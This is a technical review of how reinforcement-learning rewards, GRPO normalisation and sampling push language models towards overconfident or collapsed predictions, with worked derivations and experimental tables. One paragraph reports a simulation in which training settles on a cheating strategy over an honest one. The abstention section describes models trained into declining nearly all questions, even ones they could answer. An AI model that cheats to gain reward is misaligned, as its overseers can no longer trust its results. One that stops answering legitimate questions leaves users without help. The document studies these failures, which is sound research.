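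The failure on HotpotQA occurred because the model kept giving its three answers confidences that added up to 1, although the right answer was among them on fewer than 30% of the questions. The reward favours a much lower total, but Puri and colleagues found that the model did not explore enough during training to learn this.

Lack of variety in a model's stated confidence is harmless once the model has found the right number, but before that it can block learning, because policy gradient can't reward a statement that the model never samples. Suppose a model writes "100%" after its answer to the customer's message on 999 tries out of 1,000, and "60%" on the other, and that the Brier penalty is clearly lower for "60%". With 32 sampled responses per question, the number that Damani and colleagues used, "60%" would appear at least once for only about 3% of such messages.

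## How sampling and normalisation can push predictions to extremes

A strictly proper reward has the highest expected value when a model reports the true probabilities, but training follows estimates of the reward's slope, which can lead the model to other predictions. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models on the strictly proper log score using four algorithms, and one of them, GRPO, still produced predictions of 1% and 99%. They traced the problem to the step in which GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards.

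### GRPO with and without the division

The paper's first experiment uses a toy model that answers 10,000 yes/no questions in 20 categories. Each category's true rate of "yes" is a random number between 0 and 1. The model has 99 logits for each category, one for every report from 1% to 99%. It samples a report, and the reward is the log of the probability that this report gave to the recorded answer.

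The four algorithms differ in how they turn rewards into advantages. PPO trains a second model to estimate the average reward and subtracts that estimate. RLOO subtracts the mean reward of the other samples in the group. The other two are GRPO with and without its division by the standard deviation.

Under standard GRPO, predictions ended at 99% for every category with a true rate above one half and at 1% for every category with a true rate below it. Under the other three algorithms, predictions ended close to the true rates.

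In the second experiment, Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, predicted the results of real biology experiments. It estimated the probability that suppressing one gene would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity in cells, written as a percentage from 1 to 99. Training sampled four responses per question. The test questions were about suppressed genes that did not appear in the training data.

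| Algorithm | ECE, toy model | ECE, gene experiments | AUROC, toy model | AUROC, gene experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 23.9 points | 29.2 points | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.2 points | 3.6 points | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.2 points | 4.0 points | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.5 points | 3.8 points | 0.82 | 0.72 |

Accuracy was 75% for all four algorithms in the toy model and 67% or 68% in the gene experiments, so a team that checked only accuracy would have missed the problem. If the true rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, reports of 1% and 99% differ from them by 24 points on average. The toy GRPO run was therefore about as miscalibrated as its available reports allowed.

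The 29 points for Qwen3-4B reflect a GRPO checkpoint taken long after GRPO's validation reward had begun to fall. Bereket and Leskovec picked the training step with the best validation reward for the three other algorithms and evaluated GRPO at the same step to see where it converged. An earlier GRPO checkpoint would probably have been better calibrated.

They also ruled out clipping as a cause. Clipping is a limit that PPO and GRPO place on how far one batch of samples can change the model. In the toy model, making this limit much tighter barely changed any of the results.

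### Why the division favours overconfidence

All reports in a group are scored against the same recorded answer. GRPO therefore computes one standard deviation when the answer is "yes" and a different one when it is "no", so the rewards for the two outcomes are on different scales.

Suppose the true probability is 0.6 and a group contains two reports, 0.6 and 0.7. If the answer is "yes", the report of 0.7 scores higher by log(0.7/0.6), or 0.154. If the answer is "no", it scores lower by log(0.4/0.3), or 0.288. Since "yes" happens 60% of the time, the report of 0.7 scores 0.023 lower on average, so 0.6 is the better report.

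With only two rewards, each is the same distance from their mean, and that distance is also their standard deviation, so the advantages after the division are always +1 and −1. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, point out that the advantages in groups of two therefore depend only on which reward is larger, not on the size of the rewards.

| Answer | Probability | Score of 0.7 minus score of 0.6 | Same difference after division |
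|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.6 | +0.154 | +2 |
| No | 0.4 | −0.288 | −2 |
| Average | | −0.023 | +0.4 |

The log score favours 0.6 over 0.7 because reporting 0.7 loses nearly twice as much on a "no" as it gains on a "yes". The division makes the loss and the gain equal in size, so the report that scores higher more often gets the higher average reward. The same arithmetic favours 0.8 over 0.7 and 0.99 over 0.98.

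Larger groups have the same problem once the sampled reports lie close together. Let the reports cluster around x with a spread of δ, and let s be the true probability. On a "yes", the log score rises by 1/x per unit of report and the rewards have a standard deviation of δ/x, so the slope after division is 1/δ. On a "no", it is −1/δ. The average slope is

(2s − 1)/δ

which is positive at every x if s is above one half. No report between the extremes is stable, and the reports rise until they reach the highest one available. The Brier score gives the same result, because the division cancels its slopes in the same way. Bereket and Leskovec expected other strictly proper scores to behave like this but left the proof open. The calculation supports them, at least for closely clustered reports in large groups.

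The bias is absent at the start of training. If the reports cover the range from 1% to 99% evenly, the two standard deviations are equal and the division only rescales the update. The bias appears as the reports become more alike, which fits the early peak in GRPO's validation reward.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, extend the analysis to any number of outcomes. In large groups, they prove, the division makes the update behave as if the true distribution were

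q̃_k ∝ q_k / (σ_k + ε)

where σ_k is the standard deviation of the scores when outcome k occurs, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Since σ_k depends on the current reports, this effective target moves during training. For a yes/no question with a true probability of 0.6 and reports clustered at 0.6, it is 0.69. Once the reports reach 0.69, it is 0.77.

Suppose small, independent noise on each logit scatters the reports for the customer's message around q. The scores then vary least when the customer wants a refund, and the effective target is (0.74, 0.20, 0.06). But the distortion does not always favour the most likely option. If the sampled reports give "invoice" nearly the same probability, σ_k for that outcome is small, and dividing by it inflates the outcome's weight.

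Ye and colleagues tested this on GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model that searched the news and then forecast events from a prediction market. They trained it with the Brier score and with the log score, each with and without the division. Under either reward, the division made probabilities too extreme and worsened both scores as training went on, but did not significantly change accuracy. An earlier forecasting paper, *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), also tried GRPO without the division. It argues that models learn calibration from rare, heavily penalised errors, and that the division reduces the effect of those errors on training.

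### Scoring the group against a soft target

The bias arises only when the outcome varies between groups. Suppose a team knows that the true probability is 0.6 and gives each report its expected log score, rather than its score on a sampled answer. A report of 0.7 then scores 0.023 lower than a report of 0.6 in every group. After the division, 0.6 has an advantage of +1 and 0.7 has −1, so training still favours the correct report.

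The same holds for larger groups. Each group has one standard deviation, so normalisation divides all its advantages by the same positive number, which can't change their signs or order. The report equal to the true probability never scores below the group's mean. This is a derivation, so a trained network could still behave differently. It also requires a team to know the probabilities in advance, and Bereket and Leskovec note that reliable estimates may not exist.

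Even with a fixed reward, the division can cause harm in some settings. Vojnovic and Yun analyse GRPO with its usual penalty for moving away from a reference model. The division has the same effect as multiplying the penalty's weight by the standard deviation of the rewards. As the model becomes more certain, its samples earn more similar rewards, so the penalty weakens just when it should keep the model from moving further.

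For example, suppose two answers have fixed rewards of 1.00 and 0.99, the reference model gives each a 50% probability, and the penalty weight is 0.04, which Vojnovic and Yun cite as the default in a popular training library. With large groups, their equations give the better answer a probability of 99.96% at the end of training, compared with 56% without the division.

### When subtracting the mean changes the optimum

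GRPO without the division is usually safe, because subtracting the group's mean only shrinks the average update. This holds as long as an answer doesn't affect the rewards of the other answers in its group. Some rewards are designed to break this condition, to keep a model's answers varied or to make them match a target distribution.

Suppose each sampled answer earns 2 if it is right, minus the fraction of the other answers in the group that are identical to it. The average reward J is highest at p = q. An extra "refund" contributes its own reward to the average and lowers the reward of every other "refund" in the group. The slope of J includes both effects. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves that subtracting the group's mean gives the second effect the wrong sign, so an answer gets credit for lowering the others' rewards.

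In a group of two, identical answers pay the same penalty, so it cancels when the program subtracts their mean. Only correctness remains, and the model moves to a vertex. Their formula gives these end points for the customer's message:

| Answers per group | End point with the group's mean subtracted |
|---|---|
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) |
| 4 | (0.95, 0.05, 0) |
| 8 | (0.85, 0.15, 0) |
| Very many | (0.80, 0.20, 0) |

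The prediction doesn't reach q even with unlimited samples, because the second effect disappears in a very large group, while the slope of J includes it in full. Gao and colleagues correct this by crediting each answer with the change it makes to the whole group's reward, which brings the prediction to q for any group size.

They tested both versions on Qwen3.5-9B, using survey questions with known distributions of human answers. They trained with two samples per question and did not divide by the standard deviation. Subtracting the mean raised the squared error from 0.20 to 0.49, as the model collapsed onto the majority answer. The corrected update lowered the error to 0.08.

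### Weak correction near a vertex

Updates that point in the right direction on average can still leave a model near a vertex for a long time. For example, when the model predicts (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) for the customer's message, the slope of the log-ratio reward on the "fault" logit is the model's probability for "fault" times the advantage, which is 0.01 × 3.82, or about 0.038. Cross-entropy to the soft target has the same optimum, but its slope is 0.30 − 0.01 = 0.29, more than seven times as large.

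Sampling makes the correction irregular as well as small. About 85% of groups of 16 answers contain no "fault". In 72% of groups, all 16 answers are "refund", so their rewards are equal and subtracting the mean leaves no update. Larger groups are more likely to include "fault", but the average slope remains about 0.038.

If a run stops at this stage, its prediction looks much like one from a reward whose optimum is at the vertex. Continuing the run would distinguish the two cases, because only the log-ratio reward would eventually bring the prediction back to q.

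### Models that stop answering

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that this weakness can ruin a training run in one setting. There, a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −λ, and declining to answer scores 0. The best policy is to answer only when the chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ), which is 82% for λ = 4.5.

Let P be the probability that the model answers a question and v the logit that controls it. If the answer is right with probability s, the expected score has a slope of

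P(1 − P) × [(1 + λ)s − λ]

with respect to v. The usual KL penalty for leaving the original model has a slope of P(1 − P)(v − v₀), where v₀ is the original logit. Both slopes contain the factor P(1 − P), which falls from 0.25 at P = 0.5 to 0.001 at P = 0.001. As a model stops answering, the reward that should make it resume and the penalty that should pull it back both fade.

The model has to reach that region first. If half the questions have a 90% chance of a right answer and half have a 20% chance, answering everything scores −1.475 on average with λ = 4.5, so training begins by making all answers less likely. Because the questions share parameters, becoming less likely to answer the hard ones also makes the model less likely to answer the easy ones, although answering only the easy half would score 0.225 on average. The proof also assumes that the signal the model uses to tell questions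 apart is bounded. The collapse doesn't happen if every question has its own logit.

The training curve looks healthy even as the model answers fewer and fewer questions. The average reward rises from its negative starting value towards zero, and the remaining loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t after t steps.

Che and colleagues reproduced the collapse in Qwen2.5-1.5B on trivia questions, using a training mixture that met their conditions. On 500 questions the model could answer well, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten steps in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control that removed only the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000.

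The model with 7 billion parameters also collapsed within ten steps and stayed collapsed for about 6,000 more. It then recovered, and the median returned to 1.0 before step 7,900. This was a single run, but it fits the theory's prediction of a very slow escape. The smaller model had not recovered by step 8,000.

Dividing by the standard deviation adds a second error. When the model rarely answers, a group of G samples usually contains at most one answer. That answer's advantage after division is √(G − 1) if it is right and −√(G − 1) if it is wrong, whatever the value of λ. The update therefore favours answering whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, instead of the intended 82%.

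A different penalty might prevent the collapse. Che and colleagues note that the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the original model to the current one, grows without limit as P approaches zero, so its pull on P does not fade. Vojnovic and Yun find that GRPO's usual penalty has, on average, the same slope as this divergence. But when the penalty is estimated from samples, nearly all of the pull comes from those in which the model answers, which at P = 0.00002 is about one sample in 50,000.

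Che and colleagues instead recommend that the model always answer and report a confidence, with software withholding low-confidence answers after training. When they trained the smaller model this way, the share of questions it answered at the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. They read the confidence from the model's internal state, so the result may not hold when the model writes out its confidence.

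### Noise between equally good answers

Noise can also move a model towards a vertex even when the reward doesn't favour it. Suppose half of the customers who send a certain message want a refund and half want to report a fault. With a 1/0 reward, J is 0.5 however the model divides probability between the two answers. Let p be the probability the model gives to "refund". Subtracting a baseline of 0.5 from the reward gives each sample an advantage A of +0.5 or −0.5 with equal chance.

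With a learning rate of η, sampling "refund" changes the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), by 2ηA(1 − p), and sampling "fault" changes them by −2ηAp. The average change is zero, and its variance is

4η² × 0.25 × [p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p²] = η² p(1 − p)

A model that starts at the correct 50% therefore wanders at random, in steps whose size depends on p. At p = 0.99 the variance is 25 times smaller than at p = 0.5. The model moves quickly through the middle and slows down near 0 or 1, so late in training it is likely to be close to one of them. It can return, but slowly. This is also a derivation, and it applies to a single input with its own logits. A strictly proper reward would counteract the wandering, because its J curves downwards around q.

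When rewards are graded, dividing by the standard deviation can make such noise worse. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) explains that if the answers in a group are almost equally good, the division magnifies tiny, noisy differences between their rewards. Dropping the division improved both the quality and the variety of the model's writing when the rewards came from a learned reward model, but made little difference on mathematics with exact 1/0 rewards.

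Luck in sampling can affect the result of training even when the rewards contain no noise. Geodesic, a research group that studies how a model's starting point affects reinforcement learning, simulated three options, two with the same high reward and one with a lower reward. With exact slopes, training widens any lead that one good option already has over the other. Geodesic also started runs with the two good options level and estimated the slopes from samples. These runs ended at different mixtures of the two, depending on which option the first few samples happened to include. Smaller groups and a higher learning rate spread the end points further apart.

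That feedback depends on the inferior option. While that option still has some probability, both good options have a positive advantage, and the more common one is reinforced more. Once the inferior option is rare, most groups contain only equal rewards, and the updates nearly stop. Some of these runs therefore end between the vertices, whereas noisy rewards would keep the probabilities changing.

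In another of Geodesic's models, an honest strategy succeeds on 80% of tasks and a cheating one always succeeds. Exact training eventually settles on cheating, but if cheating starts out rare, a long period of honesty comes first. With sampling and the same start, training discovers cheating early in some runs but not in others. Geodesic says these models don't prove that language models behave the same way.

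### Is the update equation to blame?

A more radical view is that policy gradient itself causes the collapse. In *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, Turner and Einhorn consider a model that completes "We had a" with either "wedding" (reward 1) or "party" (reward 0.5). The baseline is a running estimate of the reward, and in their example it equals the last reward received.

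The first "wedding" has an advantage of 1, which raises its probability from 50% to 73%. The baseline is now 1, so the next "party" has an advantage of −0.5, and "wedding" rises to 82%. The "party" sample also lowers the baseline to 0.5, so the next "wedding" has a positive advantage again. This cycle repeats, so one modest difference in reward produces an unlimited number of updates in favour of "wedding".

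Turner proposes subtracting a separate reward estimate for each answer. Once the estimate for "wedding" reaches its actual reward of 1, sampling "wedding" again gives an advantage of zero and no further update. In the example, "wedding" stops at 62%. In general, this method multiplies each answer's initial probability by exp(r_a), where r_a is the answer's reward, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

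Several commenters disputed the diagnosis. One argued that the bouncing baseline comes from a poorly chosen learning rate and doesn't cause the collapse. Turner replied that his update converges even with a constant learning rate. But the objection seems right about the cause. Even if the baseline exactly equals the expected reward J, and so doesn't bounce, "wedding" has an advantage of 0.5(1 − p), where p is its probability. This advantage is positive until p reaches 1. The collapse therefore comes from the expected reward, which is highest when p = 1.

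Another objection was that the real problem is exploration, since a model can't learn about answers it rarely tries. Turner's example doesn't depend on that, because its model samples both answers. A third objection was that penalties for low entropy or for moving away from a reference model already prevent collapse, and their optimum is easy to analyse. In this simple setting, Turner's end point is the optimum under a KL penalty of weight 1 for moving away from the initial model.

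His update therefore avoids the vertex, but its predictions are not necessarily calibrated. For the customer's message, the average 1/0 rewards move equal probabilities to (0.426, 0.316, 0.258). With the reward log q_a, the update, like the KL penalty, reaches q from equal probabilities but makes an already calibrated model overconfident.

Einhorn tested the update on a small transformer that played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. With PPO, the model immediately learned the best strategy, alternating between cooperation and defection. With the new update, it kept a mixture of actions, but the results varied between runs and seemed to drift towards equal probabilities. Some commenters said that certainty is desirable when one option is clearly harmful. In a later footnote, Turner wrote that evidence had made him less inclined to blame reinforcement learning from human feedback for collapse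 in language models.

### What larger groups and longer runs can fix

Sampling can affect the end of a training run in three ways. It can change J, as when a program scores one sampled answer instead of the whole report. It can make the average update differ from the slope of J, as GRPO's division does when outcomes vary. Or it can leave both intact and add only noise and delay. These cases respond differently to more computation:

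| Cause of an extreme prediction | Effect of sampling | Larger groups | Longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/0 reward for one sampled answer | Changes J | No help | More certainty |
| Division by the standard deviation, with varying outcomes | Changes the average update | Bias remains | More certainty |
| Subtracting the mean when rewards depend on the group | Changes the average update | Reduce the bias but don't remove it | No help |
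| Rare answers near a vertex | Adds noise and delay | Steadier updates | Eventual return to the optimum |
| Noisy rewards for equally good answers | Adds noise | Slower wandering | More wandering |

Sampling only partly explains the delay near a vertex, because the exact slope is also small there. A decision model with three options can compute the average over answers exactly, so it never misses the rare ones. Under the log-ratio reward, however, its prediction would still begin moving back from (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) with a slope of 0.038. Cross-entropy would make that slope more than seven times as large without moving the optimum.

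## Experiments that separate the reward from the sampling

Many comparisons between training methods change the reward and the sampling together. For example, replacing a 1/0 reward on sampled answers with cross-entropy moves the optimum and also removes the sampling, so either change could explain better calibration. A few preprints from 2026 come closer to changing one thing at a time. They mostly use decision models, which have so few options that a program can compute an average over answers exactly as well as estimate it from samples.

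### One target for every version of a question

Noh and colleagues ran the most complete set of comparisons. Their method, CORE, corrects a fault in vision decision models, which answer multiple-choice questions about images. When several options are merged into one, these models tend to give the merged option less probability than the sum for the options it contains. For a question about where a guitar is relative to a dog, a model with 0.85 billion parameters gives 0.98 to the correct option, "upper left", but only 0.31 to "upper left or bottom right" when that is offered as a single option. Over 3,427 merged options, the model's probability for a merged option was on average 11.5 points below the sum.

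CORE asks each training question in several versions, with options reordered, merged, dropped or added, and trains all the answers towards one distribution over the original options. As described earlier, this target mixes the label h, smoothed by 5%, with the frozen model's answer m:

q = 0.3 h + 0.7 m

Suppose the frozen model answers the customer's message with (0.2, 0.45, 0.35) and the record says "refund". The target is then (0.43, 0.32, 0.25). If the last two options are merged into "fault or invoice", the target for that option is 0.57. These targets are soft, but they differ from the true distribution (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), so a model could match them exactly and still be miscalibrated.

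Noh and colleagues measured ECE over all versions of the questions that contain the right answer. They also measured how far the answers to different versions disagree, which they call the partition violation. For a version with merged options it is

V = ½ Σ_B |p(B) − Σ_{k in B} P(k)|

where p(B) is the probability of the presented option B, and P(k) is the probability of the original option k when the model sees the original question. If the model gives the customer's message (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) but gives "refund or fault" only 0.7, both presented options are off by 0.2 and V is 20 points. V provides a second check on whether training reached the target, because a model that matches every target has a V of zero.

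The training set had 2,310 items, and the test set had 1,050 different items from the same seven benchmarks. Each item had 3 to 6 options. A main run took 600 steps with four items per step, which is about one pass through the training set. The table shows the results for the 0.85-billion-parameter model, averaged over seeds where there were several.

| Reward or loss | Target | Answers sampled? | Seeds | ECE | Partition violation |
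|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | none | no | none | 5.6 | 14.8 |
| log q_a (five pilot runs) | mixture | yes | 1 | 26.0 to 27.3 | 15.2 to 20.1 |
| log q_a − log p_a | mixture | yes | 5 | 1.7 | 5.8 |
| log q_a − log p_a, scaled per question | mixture | yes | 3 | 2.0 | 6.1 |
| −KL(p‖q) | mixture | no | 3 | 1.5 | 5.8 |
| Cross-entropy to q | mixture | no | 3 | 2.0 | 5.7 |
| log q_a − log p_a | frozen model only | yes | 3 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
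| log q_a − log p_a | half label, half frozen model | yes | 3 | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| log q_a − log p_a | smoothed label only | yes | 3 | 13.3 | 11.8 |

### Changing the reward

The pilot runs and the main run used the same soft target and training data, and both scored answers sampled from the model. The main difference is the term −log p_a, which moves the optimum from a vertex to q. ECE rose from 5.6 points to at least 26.0 without this term and fell to 1.7 with it.

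Each pilot used a single seed, while the main run used five, and four of the five pilots stopped after 200 steps. The fifth ran for 600, but it trained only on the hardest quarter of the questions and gave a bonus for answers that were rare among the samples. Its ECE was 26.5 points, against 26.0 for the same setup after 200 steps, so the shorter length of the other pilots probably matters little. The main run's seeds had a standard deviation of only 0.1 points, so an unlucky seed is an implausible explanation for the 24-point gap that all five pilots showed.

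The pilots also failed in the way the mathematics predicts. For the target (0.43, 0.32, 0.25), the reward log q_a favours certainty in "refund" on the original question. On the version that merges the other two options, it favours certainty in "fault or invoice", whose target is 0.57. A model that followed the reward on both versions would give almost all the probability to the merged option and almost none to its two members. After training in the pilots, merged options without the right answer had 3.7 to 5.2 times the combined probability of their members, compared with 0.66 times before training.

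The main run was right on 67% of the questions, and at that accuracy complete certainty would give an ECE of 33 points. If the pilots were about as accurate, their ECE of 26 points means that they were not completely certain but had moved most of the way to a vertex in 200 steps.

Noh and colleagues also trained the same model with two published methods that reward sampled answers for being right and for agreeing across option orders. ACRE ended with an ECE of 7.4 points and PA-GRPO with 16.8. A third method, LLM-as-Jev, applies cross-entropy to the labels and reached 1.9. All three used the same items and learning rate, three seeds, and an equally weighted penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty therefore didn't stop the correctness rewards from raising ECE above its starting value of 5.6. This comparison separates the reward from the sampling less well than the pilots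 do, because LLM-as-Jev changes the reward and also doesn't sample answers.

### Removing the sampling

Computing KL(p‖q) exactly removes the sampling but leaves the target and the optimum of the log-ratio reward unchanged. ECE was 1.5 points with exact computation and 1.7 with sampling. Over the three seeds that both runs share, the difference was −0.2 points, with a 95% interval of ±1.4. In a model with 8.4 billion parameters, ECE was 2.6 points with exact computation and 2.3 with sampling, a difference of 0.3 ± 0.7.

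These intervals rule out a sampling effect close to the size of the reward's effect, but not one of about a point, which is large relative to an ECE of 1.7. The estimate for the partition violation is more precise. For the smaller model, the violation differed by 0.01 points with an interval of ±0.18, so sampling had practically no effect on how consistent the model's answers were.

Cross-entropy to the same target both removes the sampling and replaces KL(p‖q) with KL(q‖p). Its ECE was 0.3 ± 2.3 points higher than the sampled reward's. The two divergences have different optima only when the model can't match its targets, so the similar ECEs suggest that this model came close to matching them, although the interval is too wide to rule out a difference.

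The setup slightly favours sampling because Noh and colleagues chose the settings for the sampled reward in earlier experiments on the evaluation items, then reused them for the exact versions. Separate tuning might have helped the exact versions a little.

CORE normally divides the advantages by a running average of the standard deviation over all questions. The scaling experiment instead divides them by each question's own standard deviation, as GRPO does. This raised ECE by 0.35 ± 0.52 points, which is no clear effect, whereas Bereket and Leskovec found an ECE of 29 points for GRPO on gene experiments. The two results are compatible because dividing by each question's standard deviation favours extreme predictions only when outcomes vary between groups, and in CORE each question has a fixed soft target.

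### Changing the target

With the log-ratio reward fixed, the target made a large difference. Training on the smoothed label alone gave an ECE of 13.3 points, 11.7 (±3.4) more than training on the mixture. Accuracy was 68.2%, against 67.1% for the mixture, a difference within seed variation. Without the label, ECE stayed low at 2.5 points, but accuracy was only 64.3%.

The 13.3 points have at least two possible causes. One is that overconfident predictions maximize the log-ratio reward on smoothed labels, so the optimum gives "refund" a probability of 0.70 instead of 0.60. The model may also have fitted individual labels too closely, which can happen under any loss.

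Noh and colleagues also trained the model with ordinary cross-entropy on the labels, using the same versions of the questions, learning rate and number of steps. Cross-entropy involves no sampling of answers, and at its optimum it doesn't have the bias of the log-ratio reward. The model's ECE was still 16.0 points (±5.2 over three seeds), so the first explanation, the reward's bias, is unlikely to explain most of the 13.3.

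LLM-as-Jev's good calibration fits the same pattern. It adds KL(m‖p) to cross-entropy on the label y, and the sum can be rearranged:

−log p_y + KL(m‖p) = −Σ_k (1[k = y] + m_k) log p_k + constant

Apart from a factor of two, this is cross-entropy to a target that is an equal mix of the label and the frozen model's prediction. (The match is approximate because their penalty applies to an average over two option orders.) The calibrated runs therefore trained towards targets that included the frozen model's uncertainty, whether or not they sampled answers.

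The mixture doesn't improve calibration in every case. In the largest model, with 26 billion parameters, the original ECE was already 1.7 points, and CORE raised it to 3.2.

### When the model can write anything

Exact computation is possible only because the options are few, so Noh and colleagues also tested a task with too many possible answers to sum over. They had Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct, a vision-language model with about 2 billion parameters, write out the text of an option instead of choosing from a list of codes. Any string of text was then a possible answer, so the log-ratio reward relied on 16 sampled answers per question.

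The alternative was cross-entropy on the listed option texts. Both methods used three seeds. Sampling reduced the original model's ECE from 24.2 points to 10.0, and cross-entropy reduced it to 4.4. The difference between the methods was 5.6 points, with a bootstrap interval over the test items of 4.7 to 6.1. Cross-entropy was also more accurate (59.2% against 58.0%) and more consistent.

The two targets differed. The sampled version reserved 5% of its target for whatever the frozen model would have written, so that every possible string had a positive target. After rescaling to the listed options, this can change the target for any option by at most 5 points, and usually by much less, so the difference probably doesn't explain most of the gap.

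That still leaves two possible causes, the sampling and the direction of the KL divergence, because this experiment changed both. Learning from samples was harder here than with the option codes, because before training the model gave the listed option texts only 79% of its probability. The share was 44% when the question had merged several groups of options, so more than half of the initial samples for those questions matched no option. For example, the model might write "8" when the option was "5 or 8".

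### Sampling whole distributions

Laya's training adds noise to the logits instead of drawing an answer, and *From Retrieval to Typed Decisions* examines this method on biomedical questions. For each item, the program draws four sets of Gaussian noise ε, adds each to the logits, and scores the four resulting distributions against the recorded answer. It then moves the logits towards the noise that scored above average:

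update = (1 / 4σ²) Σ_g ((R_g − R̄) / d) ε_g

R_g is the score of noisy distribution g, R̄ is the mean of the four scores, σ is the size of the noise, and d is the standard deviation of the scores over the whole batch of 32 items, after subtracting each item's mean.

A model that already predicts q for the customer's message might report (0.72, 0.20, 0.09) after noise is added. This change raises the log score by 0.18 if the customer wants a refund, but lowers it by 0.42 for a fault and by 0.12 for an invoice question. On average it lowers the score by 0.034, so training does not push the model to become more confident. Unlike sampling an answer, this kind of sampling preserves the scoring rule because the program scores a complete distribution each time.

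The paper proves a precise version. Without the division by d, and with a baseline that doesn't depend on the draw itself, the update is on average the exact slope of

J_σ(z) = E[ S(softmax(z + ε), y) ]

J_σ is the scoring rule S averaged over the noise around the logits z. As σ shrinks to zero, J_σ approaches the ordinary score. Using the mean of all four scores as the baseline only multiplies the average update by 3/4.

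The noise moves the optimum slightly. For the log score, the slope on logit k is q_k minus the average noisy probability of option k, so training stops when the average noisy report equals q. Noise tends to pull a high probability down, so the report without noise must be slightly higher than q to compensate. At σ = 0.4, the largest noise in the released recipe, the best prediction for "refund" is about 0.61 instead of 0.60. At the final value of σ = 0.1, it is 0.601.

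As the noise shrinks, the differences between the scores shrink too, and dividing by d scales them back up. The sampled part of the update grows roughly in proportion to 1/σ, while the cross-entropy that Laya adds to it stays the same size. But all items in a batch share the same d, so outcomes don't each get their own scale, as they do in GRPO.

### Six objectives on the same data

The paper compares six objectives on one base-size biomedical text encoder (on the order of 100 million parameters), with three seeds per objective and the same data and schedule throughout. The cross head reads the text and all the options together. The prior head adds the similarity between the text and each option, as a search engine would compute it. Accuracy in the table is scaled so that guessing scores 0 and the maximum is 100. ECE is measured after temperature scaling.

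| Objective | Accuracy, cross head | Accuracy, prior head | ECE, cross head | ECE, prior head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 70.2 | 68.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| Sum of proper scores, no noise | 70.7 | 68.5 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| Laya's released method | 67.7 | 65.3 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Laya's method without cross-entropy | not run | 65.5 | not run | 4.0 |
| Noise with an unbiased estimate | 69.2 | 67.8 | 3.7 | 3.9 |
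| Noise with exact slopes | 69.8 | 68.5 | 3.6 | 3.7 |

The last two rows best isolate the effect of the estimator, because both optimise the same smoothed score and add cross-entropy. One estimates the slope from the four scores, using the mean of the other three as the baseline for each draw and leaving out d. The other differentiates through each noisy distribution, which gives an estimate at least a hundred times less noisy. Yet the accuracies differ by less than a point and the ECEs by at most 0.2.

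Laya's released method has the same smoothed score but trails cross-entropy by 2.5 and 3.0 points of accuracy. On fixed batches, its average update pointed in almost exactly the right direction but was 3.6 to 3.8 times too large at σ = 0.4 and 14 to 15 times too large at σ = 0.1. Training clipped every update to the same length, so the oversized sampled part reduced the contribution of the cross-entropy, which has no sampling noise. Removing the division and using the independent baseline recovered 1.5 and 2.5 points.

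The paper concludes from this that noise in the estimate is a secondary factor. That may be too strong, because every run with the unbiased estimate also had cross-entropy to steady it. When the sampled term is used alone and training clips every step, the term's scale hardly matters, so the unbiased estimate would take nearly the same steps as Laya's method without cross-entropy. Laya's method reached only 65.5 without cross-entropy, 3 points below the run that used exact slopes with cross-entropy. A noisy estimate may therefore be nearly harmless only when it is combined with an exact term.

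The noise did not make the models overconfident. Before temperature scaling, Laya's method had a lower ECE than cross-entropy with the prior head, 7.0 points against 9.3. The smoothed score can't be the reason, since the version with exact slopes also optimises it and didn't have the lowest ECE. Perhaps the noisier updates fitted the training labels less closely. After scaling, though, Laya's method had the worst log score of all the objectives, so its probabilities were not better overall.

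### A case where exact slopes helped

*StartLux-Decision* reports a different result for a 4-billion-parameter model. Its experiment uses a composite objective, written here as a reward:

J = log score + ½ × utility + ½ × joint correctness − 0.05 KL(p‖m)

The utility term is the expected credit for an answer drawn from p, with partial credit on rating scales for answers close to the correct one. Joint correctness is the probability of answering all the questions about one record correctly. The reference model is m.

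Cross-entropy alone gave a calibration error of 5.1 points. The composite objective gave 3.9 with exact gradients and 5.3 with policy gradient on sampled answers. All three scored between 52.5 and 52.6 on a broad benchmark of decisions.

The composite objective isn't strictly proper, because utility and joint correctness both reward confidence as the linear score does. For a record whose only question is the customer's message, with no partial credit and no penalty, the two terms add up to one full linear score, and the best prediction is about (0.68, 0.25, 0.07). Calibration error was still lower with this objective, even though its optimum is overconfident.

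Temperature scaling may explain how calibration error fell even though the composite objective made the raw predictions sharper and raised the best-fitting temperature from 1.37 to 1.60. A lower error would be surprising only if it were measured before scaling. If the 3.9 points describe scaled probabilities, the experiment provides little evidence about what values the raw predictions would converge to.

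The two composite runs may also have differed in more than sampling. The utility term is an average over the model's own answers, so policy gradient can estimate it directly. The log score is not such an average, so a program must either differentiate it exactly or turn it into a reward for sampled answers, and the second choice can change the optimum. *StartLux-Decision* describes the sampled run as optimising the same objective, but it gives only one figure per method and no spread over seeds.

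A second experiment in *StartLux-Decision* keeps the sampling and varies the reward. The model samples a passage of reasoning and then gives its probabilities. The reward is the improvement in a proper score after the reasoning, measured with a frozen copy of the model, minus a penalty for length. The proper score is either the Brier score or one that gives more weight to confident errors.

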